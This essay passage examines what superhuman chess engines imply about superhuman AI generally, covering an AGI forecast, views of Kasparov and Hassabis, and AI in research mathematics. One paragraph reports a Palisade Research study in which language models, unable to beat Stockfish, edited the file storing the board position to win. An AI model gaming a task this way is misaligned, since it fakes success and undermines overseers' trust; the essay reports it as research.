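### Superior but not omnipotent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders draw a more reassuring lesson from chess. AlphaZero found no secret way to win, which they take as a sign that superhuman intelligence isn't omnipotent.

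"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" puts the chance at 0.4%, defining transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than a human would cost. The paper multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. Three of the steps largely involve overcoming physical or economic obstacles.

| Step | Their estimate |
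|---|---|
| AI that matches a person's work costs under $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power stations | 46% |

If a superhuman AI could find a way past all three, these estimates would become 100% and the final answer would rise from 0.4% to about 9%. So a large part of their pessimism depends on how much an AI could speed up this kind of work, and they list acceleration by AI among their main uncertainties about building chips and power stations.

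The usual reply is that the real world offers far more options than a chessboard. Chess players must take turns, and they can't buy extra pieces or take control of their opponent's. The rules exclude nearly everything that would count as a shortcut, so AlphaZero's failure to find one is weak evidence about fields with looser rules.

In early 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, asked several language models to win a game against Stockfish and let them run commands on the computer hosting the game. The models had no chance of winning by playing chess. Some instead edited the file that stored the position, leaving Stockfish with a hopeless game.

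An AI can outperform people without being perfect. Kasparov said in Business Insider's *Artificial Intelligence and the Interplay Between Machine Learning and Humans* (2017) that a machine doesn't need to solve chess, because it wins by making fewer mistakes than people do.

But people, too, have more options outside a game. They can change the rules, act together, use other AI systems or cut off the power. And some obstacles have little to do with intelligence. A better chess player finds a better move in the same three minutes, but a better engineer still has to wait for the concrete to set, and testing whether a drug works after five years takes five years. Superior intelligence should therefore help more where people are short of ideas than where they are short of time or materials. We can't infer from chess which kind of shortage is more common, because good moves are the only thing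 a chess player can run short of.

### What chess leaves out

Chess has fixed rules that a program can apply perfectly, so AlphaZero could play millions of practice games against itself and determine with certainty who had won each one. By contrast, a doctor can't practise on millions of patients, and a tax lawyer's rules change every year. Demis Hassabis, whose company built AlphaZero, said in an interview published by CMSWire that games are "a lot easier than the messy real world". He added that it remains to be seen whether techniques like AlphaZero's will work there.

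A chess game also ends with a result that nobody can dispute, whereas people argue for years about whether a school reform worked or a court decided well. This disagreement makes it harder to train an AI for such work and to know whether it has become better than the experts.

A chess player who trusts a wrong evaluation only loses a game, so the chess world could adopt engines early and discover their faults through use. Go players used KataGo for about three years before anyone exposed its trouble with rings of stones, and the delay did them no harm. If a program controlling a power grid had an equally rare fault, engineers might first learn of it when it caused a blackout.

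The biggest difference may be that an engine only suggests moves. It doesn't spend money, write to people or run other programs, and its user can close it at any time. Several decades of superhuman chess programs therefore show only that it is safe to live with a program that can do nothing except recommend chess moves, not that superhuman AI in general is safe. Even these programs have caused harm when people used them to cheat.

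### Kasparov and Hassabis in 2026

Kasparov describes himself as the first knowledge worker of the AI era to lose his job to a machine, but he still supports AI. In an essay published in September 2026, *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI*, he complains that no political leader has made the case for AI as American leaders once did for going to the Moon. He points to driverless cars that crash less often than human drivers and to a personalised cancer vaccine that had just passed its final trials. He also writes that authoritarian governments will keep developing AI even if free societies stop.

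He accepts that there are serious risks but thinks predictions of the end of the world offer few specifics. He argues that AI can't make the equipment needed for a biological weapon by itself, just as a bomb recipe on the internet doesn't come with the ingredients, so the authorities can watch for suspicious purchases. This applies Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's point about physical obstacles to another setting. It is a good reason to guard the equipment, but it is less reassuring if the person asking the AI for help already works in a laboratory.

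In an interview with the journalist Damir Marusic, published in Greek by Skai as *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, Kasparov said that human and machine intelligence differ in kind and that recent developments have confirmed this. He estimates that about 95% of daily work is repetitive and suits machines, but thinks people are better at asking the right questions. He says the real danger comes from malicious people, because humans still have a monopoly on evil and machines only multiply the good or harm they do.

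Chess could hardly have tested that last claim, since an engine has no way to do anything evil. The claim about questions is vaguer. In chess, choosing what to analyse was one of the last things people did better than engines, and programs have since taken over part of it.

Hassabis was a chess prodigy and is at least as enthusiastic about what AI can do. At Stanford in June 2026, he recalled telling investors in 2010 that his company would first solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He thinks the plan has broadly gone "unbelievably well" and now wants to build the ultimate tool for science (McDowell, 2026).

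In a video that ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) presented in August, Hassabis says that individuals or nations might do harm with technology meant for curing diseases. Kasparov shares his worry about misuse, but Hassabis also worries about AI going rogue. Both men know better than almost anyone what happened when machines overtook people at chess, yet they disagree about whether a machine could itself become the danger.

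### Research mathematics as a new test

Anicker names certain branches of mathematics among the fields that superhuman AI may reach next, and mathematics probably has more in common with chess than any other science. The rules of logic don't change, and a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. An AI system can therefore attempt large numbers of proofs and learn from the ones that pass, which gives it some of the advantages AlphaZero got from self-play.

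In mathematics, AI systems succeeded at contest problems first. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, enough for a gold medal.

Research is harder to score than chess. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a challenge of ten questions that had come up in their own work. They had answered the questions but hadn't published the answers, so no AI system could have learned them in training. They kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions.

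OpenAI initially thought six of its model's ten answers were probably correct, but dropped one after other mathematicians examined the proof. Google DeepMind counted six correct answers from its system, based on the majority opinion of the experts it consulted, who disagreed about one of the six. These are impressive results for questions of this kind, and AI models have improved since. But experts had to judge whether these answers were correct, whereas anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognize checkmate.

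Formal checking could settle such disputes by having a program verify the proof. Someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is worthless. A proof checker also cannot determine whether a theorem is interesting. In Anicker's terms, mathematics has a clear measure for correctness but none for the rest of the work, so mathematicians may defer to machines on whether a proof is correct well before they defer to them on what is worth proving.

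His other condition also holds in only part of mathematics. Olympiads resemble chess, since people enter them to compete with each other and can go on doing so without computers. Research produces theorems that other people use, and an engineer who relies on one doesn't care who proved it. Research also can't be repeated the way a game can. After a machine proves a conjecture, no mathematician can be the first to prove it, whereas two grandmasters can play again from the same position even if an engine plays it better.

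Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, so they have a reason to keep working on it after a machine has proved it. The formal proof might run to thousands of lines that a program can check but nobody can follow. Mathematicians would then have a correct answer without an explanation, much like a grandmaster studying AlphaZero's puzzles.

Chess players' experience isn't very encouraging. Markoš writes that by 2026 they hardly look for answers themselves any more. Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*, a reply to Toro, says that the best part of tournament chess used to be the argument after the game, when any onlooker could suggest a move. *Stroj, za katerega se predpostavlja, da ve*, a column in the newspaper Delo, starts from the evaluation bar in chess broadcasts and moves on to human understanding in general. Its author is more afraid that people will stop missing such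 understanding than that it will become unattainable.

Mathematicians may be better protected from this than chess players. A chess professional can win with a memorised move that she doesn't understand, at least until her opponent leaves the prepared line, but a mathematician usually has to understand the idea behind a result to build on it. That protection would weaken if machines also built on the results.
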